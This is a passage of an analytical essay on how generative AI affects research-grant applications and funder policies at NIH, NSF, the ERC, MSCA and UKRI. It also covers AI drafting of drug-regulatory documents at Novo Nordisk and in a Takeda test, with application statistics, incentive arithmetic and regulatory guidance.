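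The wording is also narrower than NIH's. NIH expects original ideas from institutions and research teams, while the statement PIs sign at UCSF uses the words "my own". Read literally, that would exclude a postdoc's contribution, which nobody can have intended. PIs will presumably sign anyway, taking it to mean something like "this is our work". A certification that people have to interpret generously before signing is weak evidence of what they did, even if a false one may carry legal liability.

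### Disclosure at NSF

NSF's *Notice to Research Community* (December 2023) encourages but does not require applicants to state in the project description whether they used generative AI, how much and for what. Unlike NIH, NSF sets no limit on how much of a proposal AI may develop. Applicants are responsible for the accuracy and authenticity of everything they submit, including what an AI wrote, and the usual rules on fabrication, falsification and plagiarism apply. NSF said it first wanted to understand how scientists were using these tools, so that it could keep administrative requirements to a minimum.

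Both of the invented applicants could comply with NSF's policy by describing what they did. The immunologist would write that an LLM drafted the text from her notes. The colleague would write that an agent suggested the topic, which reviewers might well want to know. The policy's weakness is that he has little reason to disclose this, since he would lose some credit for originality and no rule requires him to.

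Applicants to NIH have a stronger incentive to keep quiet about using AI. The May reminders advise researchers to describe clearly how they used AI in developing an application, and Mondaq's summary of the ORI guidance describes disclosure as a requirement. But an applicant who discloses heavy use gives NIH grounds to refuse the application, and disclosure does not protect against a misconduct finding. An honest applicant whose use of AI is close to what NIH prohibits is therefore worse off than one who says nothing and rewrites the sentences that look AI-written.

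### Whether NIH can enforce the rule

Rees and James Wilsdon, director of the Research on Research Institute, made the broader objection in *Nature* in April 2026. They called bans like NIH's "impossible to enforce" and an inadequate response, according to Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* (2026). They want funders to rely less on the written proposal and more on the investigator, the team and their earlier research, and to use AI to help compare candidates' records and draw up shortlists.

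The record so far is consistent with their objection. NIH does not appear to have terminated a grant or penalised a researcher under the originality rule in any public case. In May 2026 it reported only that it had "occasionally observed challenges" with the use of AI tools, without describing any. It may have turned away applications before review, which outsiders would not normally hear about. The rule has not changed. A correction that NIH (2025) published in August 2025 only repaired two web links.

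It is still too strong to call the rule impossible to enforce. Funders also struggle to detect plagiarism of ideas, and few people would drop the rule against it for that reason. A PI who lets an agent produce an application full of invented references leaves evidence that any reviewer can check, and a former lab member can report what a detector would miss. The risk of losing a grant halfway through may also deter people who would never be caught. The rule can plausibly discourage mass-produced and careless applications. It is much less likely to deter a scientist who takes the central idea from an AI and then does careful work on it, and that case matters most for whether people still choose what to pursue.

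Rees and Wilsdon's alternative, judging people by their records, would make the text less important, but it wouldn't stop that scientist either. A researcher with an excellent record can ask an agent for the next project as easily as anyone else. It would also disadvantage young scientists, who have little record to judge.

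## Rising application numbers and what other funders changed

Rees and Wilsdon begin their case against bans with application counts from 12 large funders, all partners of the Research on Research Institute. Compared with 2022, the year ChatGPT came out, these funders received 17% more applications in 2024 and 57% more in 2025, so the number grew by about a third between 2024 and 2025. In June 2026, Wilsdon said early data for that year showed even faster growth, according to Times Higher Education.

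Increases at individual schemes varied widely around the average. Applications for the British Academy's postdoctoral fellowships rose by 14%, while those for the European Union's Marie Skłodowska-Curie Actions (MSCA) postdoctoral fellowships rose by 142%. Applicants to both schemes can use the same chatbots, so something other than AI probably explains much of the difference.

### Recruitment, funding cuts and wider eligibility

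The Marie Curie fellowships pay researchers with a doctorate to work abroad, usually for one or two years, at an institution that applies with them. The scheme received 17,066 proposals in 2025, up from 10,360 the year before, according to the European Commission's *MSCA Postdoctoral Fellowships 2025 receives record number of 17,066 proposals* (2025). The success rate fell from 16.6% to 9.6%, as Times Higher Education's *‘Brutal’ success rate for European postdoctoral fellowships* (2026) reports. The next call, which closed in September 2026, still received 21,627 proposals, 27% more than in 2025, according to the European Commission's *MSCA Postdoctoral Fellowships 2026 receives record number of 21,627 applications* (2026).

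The Commission attributes the 2025 jump to researchers based outside the EU, according to Science|Business' *“Coin toss” competition for prestigious EU grants leaves many excellent projects unfunded*. Agence Europe's *EU research grants attract a record 17,058 applications from scientists worldwide* (2025) credits Choose Europe for Science, an EU campaign to attract researchers from abroad. The campaign coincided with the Trump administration's cancellation of many American research grants, and applications from researchers in the United States nearly tripled, to 998. But that rise of about 650 was less than a tenth of the total increase of 6,706. The American cuts may have had a larger indirect effect, if researchers in countries such as India or Brazil applied to Europe instead of going to the United States.

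Some of the growth probably came from applicants already in the EU. They made up about half of the 2025 applicants, or roughly 8,500 people. Their number rose from the previous year unless they made up more than four-fifths of that year's applicants.

The European Research Council (ERC), which funds scientists' own project ideas in any field, has had a similar surge in applications. Its Starting Grants give early-career researchers up to €1.5 million over five years. The call for 2027 grants drew 7,710 proposals, up 60% in a year, according to The Brussels Times' *EU research grant applications surge 60% amid €594m funding limit*. Times Higher Education's *MSCA reports 20 per cent jump in doctoral network applications* (2026) puts the projected success rate at 4.8%.

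The ERC changed its eligibility rules for this call. Researchers could previously apply between two and seven years after their doctorate, but the new call accepted anyone from graduation up to ten years afterwards, which doubled the window from five years to ten, as ERR News' *Estonia mulls additional support as competition for EU research grants intensifies* explains. If the newly eligible were 60% as likely to apply as everyone else, the change would account for the whole rise. It can't account for the increases of 22% and 13% in the two preceding calls, or for the 37% rise between 2024 and 2026 in applications for Advanced Grants, which go to senior scientists.

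Consolidator Grants, for mid-career researchers, attracted 3,060 proposals in 2026, 32% more than in 2024 but slightly fewer than in 2025. If easier drafting with AI were the main cause of the growth in applications, one would expect this number to have kept rising too. One possible reason for the slight fall is that the ERC bars low-scoring applicants from the following call, so a surge in one year leaves more people ineligible the next.

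Falling success rates also increase the number of applications, with or without chatbots. In Britain, the number of grants UKRI funds has halved in seven years while applications have risen by more than 80%, according to Chemistry World's *UKRI opens up grant proposal data to explore using AI*. An application is therefore less than a third as likely to succeed as it was seven years earlier, so a scientist who has to keep a laboratory open must submit more of them.

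Academic journals are a useful comparison because they don't run recruitment campaigns or change who is eligible. *Organization Science*, a management journal, has received 42% more submissions since ChatGPT's release, and its editors ran nearly 7,000 of them through an AI detector. WashU's *Analysis reveals AI’s impact on research, journals* (2026) reports that writing quality fell as submissions rose, and that manuscripts with very little AI text were the most likely to be published in any journal. This is only one journal, and writing a paper differs from asking for money, but the increase makes it more plausible that AI raises the number of documents people submit.

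No funder has published a similar measurement for its own surge, so nobody can say what share of the 57% is due to AI. Rees and Wilsdon write in their article that it is "not yet possible to pinpoint" the link to AI, according to Times Higher Education. Wilsdon still thinks AI is likely behind a significant portion of the rise. That seems right for the 12 funders as a group, but recruitment and eligibility could explain more than AI does for the two European schemes with the most dramatic figures.

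### When applying costs almost nothing

AI can affect the decision to apply in a way that a bit of arithmetic makes clear. If *p* is the chance of winning, *V* the value of the award and *c* the cost of applying, it makes sense to apply when

*p* × *V* > *c*

In the 2025 Marie Curie call, the Commission divided €404.3 million among 1,610 winners, or about €251,000 each. With a success rate of 9.6%, the average application was worth about €24,000 in grant money. This illustrative figure overstates the application's value to the applicant, who has to work for the money and might have found another job anyway.

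Suppose a grant is worth €250,000 to an applicant, and writing the proposal takes time worth €10,000. Applying is worthwhile if the chance of winning is at least 4%, which is the cost divided by the value. If an LLM cuts the cost to €500, the minimum chance falls to 0.2%, or one in 500. As the cost approaches zero, so does the minimum chance.

In Future Campus' *Research Grant System Teeters on the Cusp of an AI Hellscape*, a researcher describes giving an AI the title and aim of a failed grant application. After the first draft, the researcher used about twenty prompts to make minor improvements, with "little intellectual input". The result was clearer than the original, and the researcher thought it could win funding with some polishing.

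More applications lower everyone's chances, which should eventually discourage people. If all applicants were alike, they would keep coming until an application was worth only what it cost. With *M* awards, that happens when the number of applications reaches

*N* = *M* × *V* / *c*

For the 2025 fellowship budget, *N* is about 40,000 if an application costs €10,000 and about 800,000 if it costs €500. These figures are too high to be forecasts, because there are not that many eligible researchers and most would value the fellowship at less than its full price. But the formula shows why a falling success rate can't be relied on to stop the growth. If the cost falls twentyfold, the number of applications at which people give up rises twentyfold.

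The Marie Curie figures fit this pattern. The 2026 row is based on the €434 million budget reported in The Brussels Times' *700 researchers get €210m in extra EU funding* and on the assumption that fellowships stay the same size.

| Call | Proposals | Success rate | Grant money per proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 10,360 | 16.6% | €40,000 |
| 2025 | 17,066 | 9.6% | €24,000 |
| 2026 | 21,627 | about 8% (expected) | €20,000 |

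In two years, the average return on an application halved and the number of applications doubled. If nothing else had changed, worse odds should have reduced the number of applications. Easier drafting would explain the increase, and so would a rise in *V*, because a fellowship in Europe is worth more to someone who has lost a job in an American laboratory.

### What a costly proposal used to tell the funder

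The work of applying wasted scientists' time in one sense, but it also gave funders information. Suppose one researcher has a strong project with a 20% chance of a fellowship, and another has a hasty one with a 2% chance. Their applications have expected values of about €50,000 and €5,000. If applying costs €10,000, only the first researcher should apply, so a funder who receives a proposal can infer that its author thinks it has a decent chance. If applying costs €500, both should apply, and the funder learns very little from receiving a proposal.

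Reviewers could also take good writing as some evidence of good preparation, because a detailed, coherent plan is easier to write after months of thinking about the experiments. But an LLM can produce a sensible timetable for experiments the applicant has barely considered.

The effort of writing an application used to be a crude filter for funders. It kept out some weak applicants, but also good scientists with heavy teaching loads, poor English or no grant office to help them. AI drafting lets some of those scientists apply.

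*Rebuilding the Assessment System* (Salter and Salandra, 2026) reports that four in five applicants to Innovate UK, the British agency that funds business innovation, now use generative AI to prepare their bids. It concludes that a plausible application now takes much less effort to produce but no less effort to assess, which makes it less clear what the scores measure.

In an audit of 34,869 evaluations, Salter and Salandra found that assessors' marks on ten criteria behaved like a single overall judgement, so those scores were already less informative than they looked. If assessors were in effect giving one mark for general plausibility, that is probably the easiest quality for an LLM to supply. The agency has since replaced the ten criteria with five broader areas, such as why the project is needed and how the firm will carry it out.

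American procurement officials describe a steeper rise. Anil Chaudhry, an adviser at the Department of Transportation, said that a call which used to attract about 10 responses now gets 500 "because everybody puts it in a chatbot", according to FedScoop's *AI slop responses to RFPs, RFIs are overwhelming federal agencies*. He was speaking at a conference, and his figures are not a formal count. They also combine requests for proposals, in which firms compete for a contract, with requests for information, which agencies use to find out what is on the market and which never took much commitment to answer.

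Immigration and Customs Enforcement has asked vendors how to tell firms with real technical ability from those with well-written AI text. The Defense Department has reserved the right to use AI to summarise proposals and flag their strengths and weaknesses, while leaving the final choice to officials. A construction lawyer quoted by FedScoop objects that the software could misdescribe a detail that the award depends on.

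### Whether scores still separate strong proposals from weak ones

*When AI turns grant evaluation into a lottery* (Bulla and Mikula, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that proposals have become a weaker signal. Reviewers score Marie Curie proposals out of 100, with a quality threshold of 70. About 20% of proposals fell below the threshold in previous years, but only about 5% did in the latest round. Rees and Wilsdon cite the same fall, from 20% in 2018 to 5% in 2025, for these fellowships and not for all 12 of their funders.

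The number of weak proposals fell from an estimated 2,000 in 2024 (a fifth of the total) to about 850 in 2025 (5%), even though the scheme received 6,700 more proposals. If making applications easier to write had only attracted people with poor projects, the number of weak proposals should have risen.

Bulla and Mikula argue that, because of AI-assisted writing, a proposal's form no longer reflects its scientific substance. Scores now cluster near the top, where small disagreements between reviewers decide who wins. According to Science|Business, some bids that scored as high as 97 went unfunded. In *Jubilee for Dysfunctional Institutions*, Munger, a social scientist whose own ERC proposal had failed, points out that the share of proposals above a given score followed a steady trend from 2018 to 2024 and then jumped in 2025. Munger calls this "open-and-shut evidence" that the system broke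 that year.

It is good evidence that scoring changed, but weaker evidence of why. ChatGPT had been available for two full rounds before the jump. The 2025 call also drew many more applicants from outside the EU, who may have been stronger. In the same call, the European Commission introduced a new report format in which reviewers assess every aspect of each sub-criterion, which could have affected how they mark. These explanations may also work together, since an LLM that follows a checklist well may improve scores most when reviewers also use one.

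Rising scores don't prove that reviewers have become worse at finding the best projects. Reviewers could still rank proposals correctly if scores ran from 90 to 98 instead of from 60 to 95. Testing whether they have become worse would require checking whether scores predict winners' later work less well in the AI era than before, but the first winners from the 2025 round only began their projects in 2026.

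Competition for grants was already rather noisy before AI, which may have made it noisier. *Silicon Reviewers*, by Renganathan, Mumtaz and Nagaraj, puts agreement between reviewers at about 0.17, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and reports that a quarter of funding decisions would reverse with different reviewers.

Experience at the ERC is different. Mari Moora, a vice rector at the University of Tartu who has served on an ERC panel, told ERR News that the number of applications had risen but their average scientific quality had not. She saw many more that she thought AI had largely written, and found references to sources that don't exist. Moora judged these texts to be AI-generated because they were dull and unoriginal, but people also write such texts without AI. Still, her account suggests a reason for the contrast with the fellowships. An ERC panel is looking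 for an unusual idea, and fluent text that meets every criterion may do little to impress it. If so, Moora is right that a good idea, well presented, has roughly the same chance there as before, although reviewers have to read more applications to find it.

### Making failure expensive, or adding money

The ERC's 91 review panels meet in Brussels for a week at a time. Each used to handle 50 to 150 proposals, but some now have more than 250, according to *ERC President explains stricter application measures amid rising demand for funding* (Leptin, 2026). The ERC had already added panel members and asked scientists to consider whether their projects were ready, with little effect. On 16 April 2026 it announced that it would extend each of its bans on reapplying by a year. Leptin's letter gives rising demand as the reason and does not mention AI.

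More than 1,000 scientists signed a protest letter arguing that the change would discourage early-career researchers and fall hardest on people at less well-resourced institutions, as Times Higher Education's *If the ERC is the victim of its own success* reports. On 29 April, the ERC withdrew the extension for every type of grant except Synergy Grants, which fund small groups of scientists working together (ERC, 2026). Under the old rules, which still apply to the other grants, an applicant who gets a C, the lowest grade, in the first stage must sit out two years of calls, and one who gets a B must sit out one.

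Unlike a simple limit on numbers such as NIH's, these bans add a risk to applying that an LLM can't reduce. A 4.8% chance of a €1.5 million Starting Grant is worth about €72,000 in grant money. A scientist who expects a 90% chance of a B or C puts €65,000 of next year's prospects at risk by applying now, while one who expects a 40% chance risks €29,000. Because the risk is greater for weaker projects, the bans in theory restore some of the information that funders lost when writing became easier. They also give scientists a reason to decide for themselves which project is ready.

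In practice, the ban depends on reviewers grading accurately. If a good project can get a B through bad luck, the ban punishes unlucky applicants as well as careless ones. Munger adds that waiting can spoil a project. He submitted his failed proposal, to study political influencers on video platforms, a month before the 2024 American election.

The Commission has responded to demand for its own fellowships by spending more. In October 2026 it announced over €210 million extra for the fellowships and a related doctoral scheme (European Commission, *Over €210 million boost for the Marie Skłodowska-Curie Actions*, 2026). The fellowship budget for 2026 rose from €399 million to €434 million, enough for perhaps 140 more awards. Getting back to the 2024 success rate with 21,627 applicants would take roughly €900 million. Funding more good science is reason enough to increase the budget, but the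 increase won't reduce reviewers' workload. In the formula above, applications rise in proportion to the budget.

A lottery wouldn't relieve them for long either. Bulla and Mikula suggest drawing lots among proposals that reviewers can't meaningfully rank, and the head of the Estonian Research Council told ERR News that funders across Europe are considering it. This would be more honest than treating a score of 96.8 as better than 96.6. But as Munger notes, the best strategy in a lottery is to enter as many times as possible, so a funder would also have to limit entries.

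### UKRI's eight measures

UKRI has been introducing eight measures since October 2026, partly because of generative AI and partly to at least halve the time it takes to process grants by 2031.

Four of UKRI's planned changes concern the number of applications or the work of sorting them. UKRI will manage demand with universities when it expects a call to attract many applications, which will probably mean that universities choose which bids go forward. It will concentrate money for strategic priorities on larger and longer projects. It will test letting its own staff reject weak applications before expert review. It will also make more use of distributed peer review, in which applicants to a call assess one another's proposals, so the number of reviewers grows with the number of applicants.

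Two more let programme directors choose how to assess each call and try different weights for excellence and strategic fit. The remaining two are interviews or other in-person checks for higher-risk awards, and a trial of AI assessment on past applications to compare the software's conclusions with the decisions people made.

Most of these measures don't change the applicant's part of the process. If a staff member rejects a proposal that an agent wrote, a person won't necessarily think harder about the next one. Demand management does somewhat more, because a university that may send only five bids needs someone to compare them and turn down a colleague. This restores a human choice before anyone signs. Whoever chooses will read the same AI-polished text as the funder, but will usually know something about who can do the work. According to Times Higher Education, Rees complains that funders'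 quick fixes often pass the work on to universities. This fairly describes demand management, even if some of that work is worth doing.

Distributed review also takes a person's time, but only if the reviewers do the work themselves. UKRI's *Use of generative artificial intelligence in application preparation and assessment* forbids assessors to use generative AI for anything except improving the language of their reviews. Someone who had an agent write their application may be tempted to have it write their reviews too.

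The same UKRI policy is more permissive towards applicants than NIH's. Applicants may use AI even to generate ideas or hypotheses. UKRI expects them to disclose substantial use of this kind but promises that disclosure won't affect the assessment, which removes the main reason for hiding it. They must not have AI generate an application, or a section of one, "without human involvement". This requirement is easy to meet, since a person who rewrites a few sentences has been involved.

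Interviews come closest to returning a stage of the application process to a person. LLMs answer reviewers well in writing, but UKRI bans generative AI in interviews, and applicants sitting across a table would find it hard to consult a chatbot unnoticed. A panel can ask why the budget includes a third student or what happens if the second experiment fails, and someone who only skimmed the proposal before approving it will struggle to answer. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, an interview tests whether the person with formal authority over the request also has the information that real authority depends on.

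An interview doesn't reveal who had the idea. The hypothetical scientist who picked one of an AI agent's five suggestions and then designed the experiments himself would probably interview very well. Interviews also take a lot of time. If the Commission interviewed two finalists for every Marie Curie fellowship for half an hour each, the interviews would take about 1,600 hours, multiplied by the number of people on the panel. Rising application numbers are pushing some funders away from interviews. The Estonian Research Council says funders are discussing whether final-round interviews contribute enough to justify the time they take.

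The trial of AI assessment is a cautious start, since it doesn't affect any applicant's funding. Its weakness is that it compares the software with human decisions. If a quarter of those decisions would change with different reviewers, software that matched them perfectly would reproduce a good deal of chance. Moora also worries that AI would mark down original ideas because they are unfamiliar. That would be a serious fault when AI-heavy proposals are already closer to what agencies funded before.

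CRANE, a UKRI-supported network that funds cybersecurity research, had meanwhile gone much further. It used AI to reject half of the proposals in a call before any person had read them, according to Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026). Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026) reports that CRANE promised to reassess all of them after a backlash. The La Caixa Foundation in Spain has tried a milder version. Its model screens out about one in six proposals in a biomedical call, but two people check each rejection, according to Science|Business. This saves less labour but gives people a chance to notice when the model rejects a good proposal.

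### Judging the scientist instead of the proposal

Rees and Wilsdon would rather judge people by their records, because they think AI can't simulate ten years of solid experiments, whereas anyone can produce a polished plan in an afternoon. The software they have in mind would check each candidate's publications, collaborations, range of methods and career against the claims in the application.

One objection to relying on track records is that it rewards those who have already won, because money produces papers, which would then bring in more money. Rees and Wilsdon concede the danger and call for care and transparency to protect early-career researchers, less prestigious institutions and emerging fields. Before the ERC existed, young scientists in some European countries had to wait for a professor to retire or die, the neuroscientist Bart De Strooper told Times Higher Education. ERC grants,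 awarded almost entirely for the excellence of a proposal, let them start earlier, an opportunity they could lose if funders relied more on records.

The harm extends to research topics as well as people. In *AI exposes what grant review really measures*, Trattner and LaRosa (2026) imagine a researcher who wants to study how AI-driven news systems serve a language with few speakers. There is no dataset, accepted measure of success or media partner, so the researcher might spend the first year putting these in place. A rival who studies a popular English-language system has all of these and some early results. A panel could reasonably prefer the rival each time, and the lack of earlier research on the small language would keep it poorly studied. Trattner and LaRosa criticise rewarding readiness in general, but a system based on track records would make the problem worse because the rival will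 also have more publications.

Judging applications by their text also favors some institutions. Strupler (2026), in *The MSCA Postdoctoral Fellowships 2025 Evaluation Report*, calculates that applicants hosted in Switzerland, Austria and Belgium had success rates above 12%, against 6% in Ireland, and suspects that better support with applications explains part of the gap. Many universities run seminars and employ staff to help candidates for these fellowships. An LLM gives everyone some of that help, so switching now to judging applicants by their records could take away an advantage that weaker institutions have just gained.

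The claim that AI can't simulate a record also has a problem. AI can't easily fake past discoveries, but it can probably help people publish, as the study that Dolan describes suggests. A funder that counts papers will find after a few years that papers, like applications, have become easier to produce. In the meantime, the records least affected by AI will belong to older scientists. To avoid these problems, reviewers would have to read a few of each candidate's best papers closely, which they don't have time to do.

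Henrik Toft Simonsen, a plant biologist, proposes almost the opposite. He would cut the first stage of an ERC application to three or four pages and remove the CV, so that reviewers judge the idea rather than the person. De Strooper would cut it to one page. Shorter applications take even less work to write, so funders could receive more of them, but reviewers could read each one quickly, and there is little point in demanding ten pages of detail if an LLM supplies it. A one-page application with no CV would give newcomers the best chance, but it would also make it easiest to submit an idea that came from a chatbot.

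Neither approach establishes who decides what to pursue, and a scientist funded on past work may not choose the next project until the money arrives. An applicant's record is more useful for checking whether they could do the work than for ranking everyone who could. Funders can then judge a short proposal on its idea and interview the applicant to test whether they understand it. That combination would protect newcomers better than profiles alone, but reviewers will have time for interviews only if funders also limit the number of applications.

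## Drug-approval documents at Novo Nordisk

A drug application mostly reports trials that have already taken place. Its drafters therefore have less room to choose what to ask for than the drafters of a grant proposal, who can shape work that nobody has done yet. But drug approval can be worth billions of dollars a year, and mistakes in the application can harm patients.

The best-documented use of AI for these applications is at Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of the diabetes and obesity drugs Ozempic and Wegovy. In mid-2023 the company began building NovoScribe, a system that writes clinical study reports.

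### What a clinical study report is for

A clinical study report is the full account of one drug trial, including how the company designed and ran it, what happened to the patients and what the statistical analysis found. MongoDB's *From 12 weeks to 10 minutes*, a customer story from the firm that supplies NovoScribe's database, lists doctors, researchers and legal teams among the readers of these reports. The most important readers are regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the European Medicines Agency (EMA), who use the reports to judge whether the drug works and is safe enough to sell. The company also needs the reports to complete the common technical document, a larger file containing the results of all the relevant trials.

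Before NovoScribe, statisticians turned trial data into tables and figures, and medical writers copied the numbers into templates and wrote the text around them. Colleagues then checked every number and made sure the sections were consistent. Waheed Jowiya, who leads digitalisation strategy at Novo Nordisk, says each day saved in bringing a medicine to market can add around $15 million in revenue. Few medicines earn that much, which is about $5.5 billion a year, but the company has good reason to work hard to save a few weeks.

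### How NovoScribe writes one

The process still starts with statistics. For a trial of an obesity drug, these might include the average weight loss in each group and the number of patients who had nausea. NovoScribe then searches a library of text fragments, each stored with a list of numbers that represents its meaning, much like the coordinates Qian and colleagues used to compare abstracts. It picks the fragments that best match the statistics, and an LLM combines them with the trial's results to draft the report section by section. In this method, called retrieval-augmented generation, the model receives the relevant material with the request, so it doesn't have to rely on what it learned in training. The company has used several models, including Anthropic's Claude.

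People review the text at two points. For the library, a person chooses the best of five possible versions of a passage, and that version then goes into the database, according to a second customer story from MongoDB. Tobias Kröpelin, NovoScribe's technical lead, explains that LLMs are probabilistic, and that a tightly regulated company can't just assume the model does the right thing. Medical writers and other experts also review the finished draft. The software shows the source of every passage, so they can compare the text with the data before they approve it.

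Choosing among five versions of a passage gives a person less control than writing it, because all five might leave out the same caveat. The choice can also affect many reports, since a standard sentence about side effects that is slightly too reassuring could be repeated in each one.

### Ten minutes, and who reports it

Most of the published figures come from Novo Nordisk's suppliers, including MongoDB, Anthropic and AWS, Amazon's cloud business, which hosts the system. Anthropic's figures appear in *Novo Nordisk accelerates clinical documentation and drug development with Claude*, and AWS's in a customer story. *Time is life* (Bichard and Mertensmeyer, 2025) contains notes on a talk by Jowiya and his colleague Louise Lind Skov. Bichard and Mertensmeyer work for Ona, which also sells software to drug companies.

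| Account | Before | With NovoScribe |
|---|---|---|
| MongoDB, first story | 12 weeks | 10 minutes |
| MongoDB, second story | up to 19 weeks, 42 full-time staff | 90% less writing time, 3 staff |
| Anthropic | more than 10 weeks | 10 minutes |
| AWS | up to 15 weeks, 40 to 50 people | minutes, 3 people |
| Bichard and Mertensmeyer | 6 to 15 weeks, 60 full-time staff | first draft on the day the data arrive, "minimal" staff |

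All five accounts rely on the same small team at Novo Nordisk, which built the system and has good reason to be proud of it, so they are not independent measurements.

Ten minutes is only how long the software takes to produce a draft. Cutting 12 weeks by 90% would still leave about six working days, which Jowiya says go into quality checks. Kröpelin explains that "we can't have a machine owning the document."

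Skov and Jowiya said the company had finalised 172 reports this way in two years, or 86 a year. A writer used to produce about 2.3 a year, so 86 would have taken about 37 people, which fits the older headcounts reasonably well. If three people now handle all 86, they have about eight working days of one person's time for each report. For a 300-page report, the maximum length MongoDB gives, that is around 40 pages a day, which seems manageable. But Bichard and Mertensmeyer give a range of 500 to 3,000 pages, and nobody could check 3,000 pages closely in eight days.

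Statisticians and doctors also review a report, so the three are probably not its only readers. Novo Nordisk has other writers too. An undated company job advertisement describes a medical-writing department of more than 200 people worldwide, who also write other kinds of document.

Yseop, which sells similar software to large drug companies, puts the typical saving on drafting a clinical study report at only around 30%, according to *As FDA pushes agency-wide generative AI* (Buntz, 2025). Novo Nordisk may have a better system, or more thoroughly standardised data and wording. But Yseop has no reason to understate what such software can do, so 90% is unlikely to be normal for the industry.

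Bichard and Mertensmeyer also report that the system has passed inspections by the FDA, the EMA and the Japanese authorities, and that regulators preferred the AI-written reports as more complete and less subjective. In their subtitle, they make the stronger claim that AI reports pass FDA inspection "better than human written versions", which their own notes don't support. The preference is plausible, because text assembled from standard parts should be consistent, but the evidence given for it is the company's account of what regulators told it.

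### Drafting time is not approval time

Sadam and Roy of Reuters reported in May 2026 that Novo Nordisk used to need about a year and a half from the last patient's last visit to its first filing with a regulator. A company executive told them that AI now shortens this "by months". If writing a report took 12 of those roughly 78 weeks, and AI removed all 12, the wait would fall by about 15%. Faster writing alone can't meet the company's goal of cutting the time it takes to bring a drug to market by up to two-thirds.

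Pharmaceutical Technology cites a 2014 FDA analysis in which half of the applications for new drugs failed at the first attempt. Those that succeeded after resubmission took a median of 435 days longer, about five times as long as writing a report by hand. A fast draft that leads to a rejection would therefore lose far more time than it saved.

### A test at Takeda with a stated design

*Human-AI Collaboration Increases Efficiency in Regulatory Writing* (Eser, Gozin and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that outsiders can examine in more detail. It involved a document from an earlier stage of drug development, the investigational new drug application, which asks the FDA for permission to try a drug on people for the first time. The test used AutoIND, software from a firm called Weave, and two old applications from the Japanese drug company Takeda that the FDA had already cleared.

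The team gave AutoIND the laboratory and animal studies behind each application and had it write summaries of the drug's effects, how it moves through the body and how toxic it is. One application had 61 source reports totaling 18,870 pages, and the other had 58 totaling 11,425. A regulatory writer and an engineer first tuned the instructions on five reports from each application and left those reports out of the quality assessment. An experienced writer then scored the drafts from 0 to 3 on many points in seven categories.

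| | First application | Second application |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting by hand (estimate) | about 100 hours | about 100 hours |
| Drafting with AutoIND | 3.7 hours | 2.6 hours |
| Overall quality score | 69.6% | 77.9% |
| Emphasis, toxicity summary | 6.7% | 37% |
| Completeness, toxicity summary | 32% | 59% |

The drafts scored highest on correctness, above 89% in every section, but they still contained serious mistakes. One gave the onset of an effect as 11 hours instead of 7, and another described a decrease in a measurement as an increase. The drafts were also three to five times as long as expert-written documents, yet 35% of the summaries lacked essential details of the study design.

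The low scores for emphasis matter most to anyone who has to approve such a draft. The software wrote at length about methods and only briefly about results. A reviewer can catch a wrong number by looking it up, but a summary can be accurate in every sentence and still make a harmful effect hard to find among pages of laboratory procedure. To notice this, the reviewer has to know which finding should have come first.

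Eser and colleagues report no critical regulatory errors, but two failures they describe look critical by their own definition. They had defined such an error in advance as one likely to change how a regulator interprets safety, efficacy or compliance. One of their examples was omitting the mandatory analysis of dose formulations, which checks that the animals received the dose the study states, and every draft omitted it. Their other example was a mistake about the highest dose that causes no observed harm, a figure that helps set the first dose for people. The drafts assigned such doses to test-tube experiments, where the concept doesn't apply.

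The time saving is also less certain than the 97% figure suggests. Takeda's writers estimated the 100 hours from experience, and nobody timed how long it took to make AutoIND's drafts fit to submit. If an AI draft needed 50 more hours of editing than a human one, the saving would fall to about 46%. Only one assessor scored the drafts, and that assessor didn't score the original human-written summaries for comparison. The drafts never went to the FDA, and nearly all of the authors had a financial stake in Weave or Takeda.

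AutoIND ran on GPT-4 Turbo, which is far behind the models of late 2026. Current software probably makes fewer of these mistakes, and the team believes better instructions would fix many of them. But the pattern is a reason for caution about Novo Nordisk's figures, which cover speed and staffing and include no published quality scores.

### How regulators treat AI drafting

The FDA's main document on the subject is *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making*, a draft guidance from January 2025. It offers companies a seven-step method for showing that an AI model is credible enough for a particular job, such as predicting how a drug will behave in the body. Companies should supply more evidence when the risk from a wrong model is greater.

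The FDA's guidance on AI excludes AI that companies use for "operational efficiencies", such as drafting a regulatory submission, managing internal workflows or allocating resources. The exclusion applies only where the use doesn't affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of a study's results.

That condition is harder to apply to a clinical study report than to a cover letter. *Practical considerations for using AI in analyzing clinical data*, advice to drug companies from the law firm Hogan Lovells, treats AI as a low-risk drafting assistant when it writes background sections, or executive summaries of study reports "prepared by traditional methods". NovoScribe writes the study report itself. Its defenders can reply that it interprets very little, because it takes its numbers from conventional statistics and its wording from approved text. This argument is fair as long as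 the LLM only assembles that material, but weaker if the LLM also selects which results to mention, because that choice could affect how a regulator understands the drug's safety.

The FDA has not finalised the draft. Its web page for the draft is labelled "Not for implementation", and Drug Discovery News lists it as still pending in 2026. Even a final version would only be a recommendation, because FDA guidance generally isn't binding. In July 2026, the agency's drug centre added a second document to its plans, covering how to check AI-based software used in manufacturing and clinical investigations, according to *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more* (Eglovitch, 2026).

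Florian Lasch, a statistician at the European Medicines Agency (EMA), acknowledged in October 2025 that companies use generative AI in their submissions. Craven (2025), in *Convergence*, reports that Lasch said the risks to patients and to regulation "need to be managed" and promised guidelines on AI in clinical development within a year. In January 2026 the EMA and the FDA released ten joint principles, including a "human-centric" design and a clear statement of what the AI is for. The principles concern AI that generates evidence (FDA, 2026), so they don't settle how much of a report an LLM may write. Thomas Brookland of the Swiss drug company Roche argues that first drafts are currently unregulated and should remain so, to avoid slowing innovation.

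The argument for not restricting AI drafting is that the company is responsible for the text whoever wrote it. Hogan Lovells expects the FDA to hold the company accountable even when an outside vendor runs the AI. It also describes a warning letter about manufacturing standards in which the FDA said that a company using AI to create documents must check that they are accurate and comply with the rules. A company official also has to sign the application. NIH, by contrast, tries to limit how much of a grant application AI may develop, which is much harder to enforce. A drug regulator needs such a rule less because it cares whether the report is true and has little interest in whether the writing is original.

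### What people decide before the drafting starts

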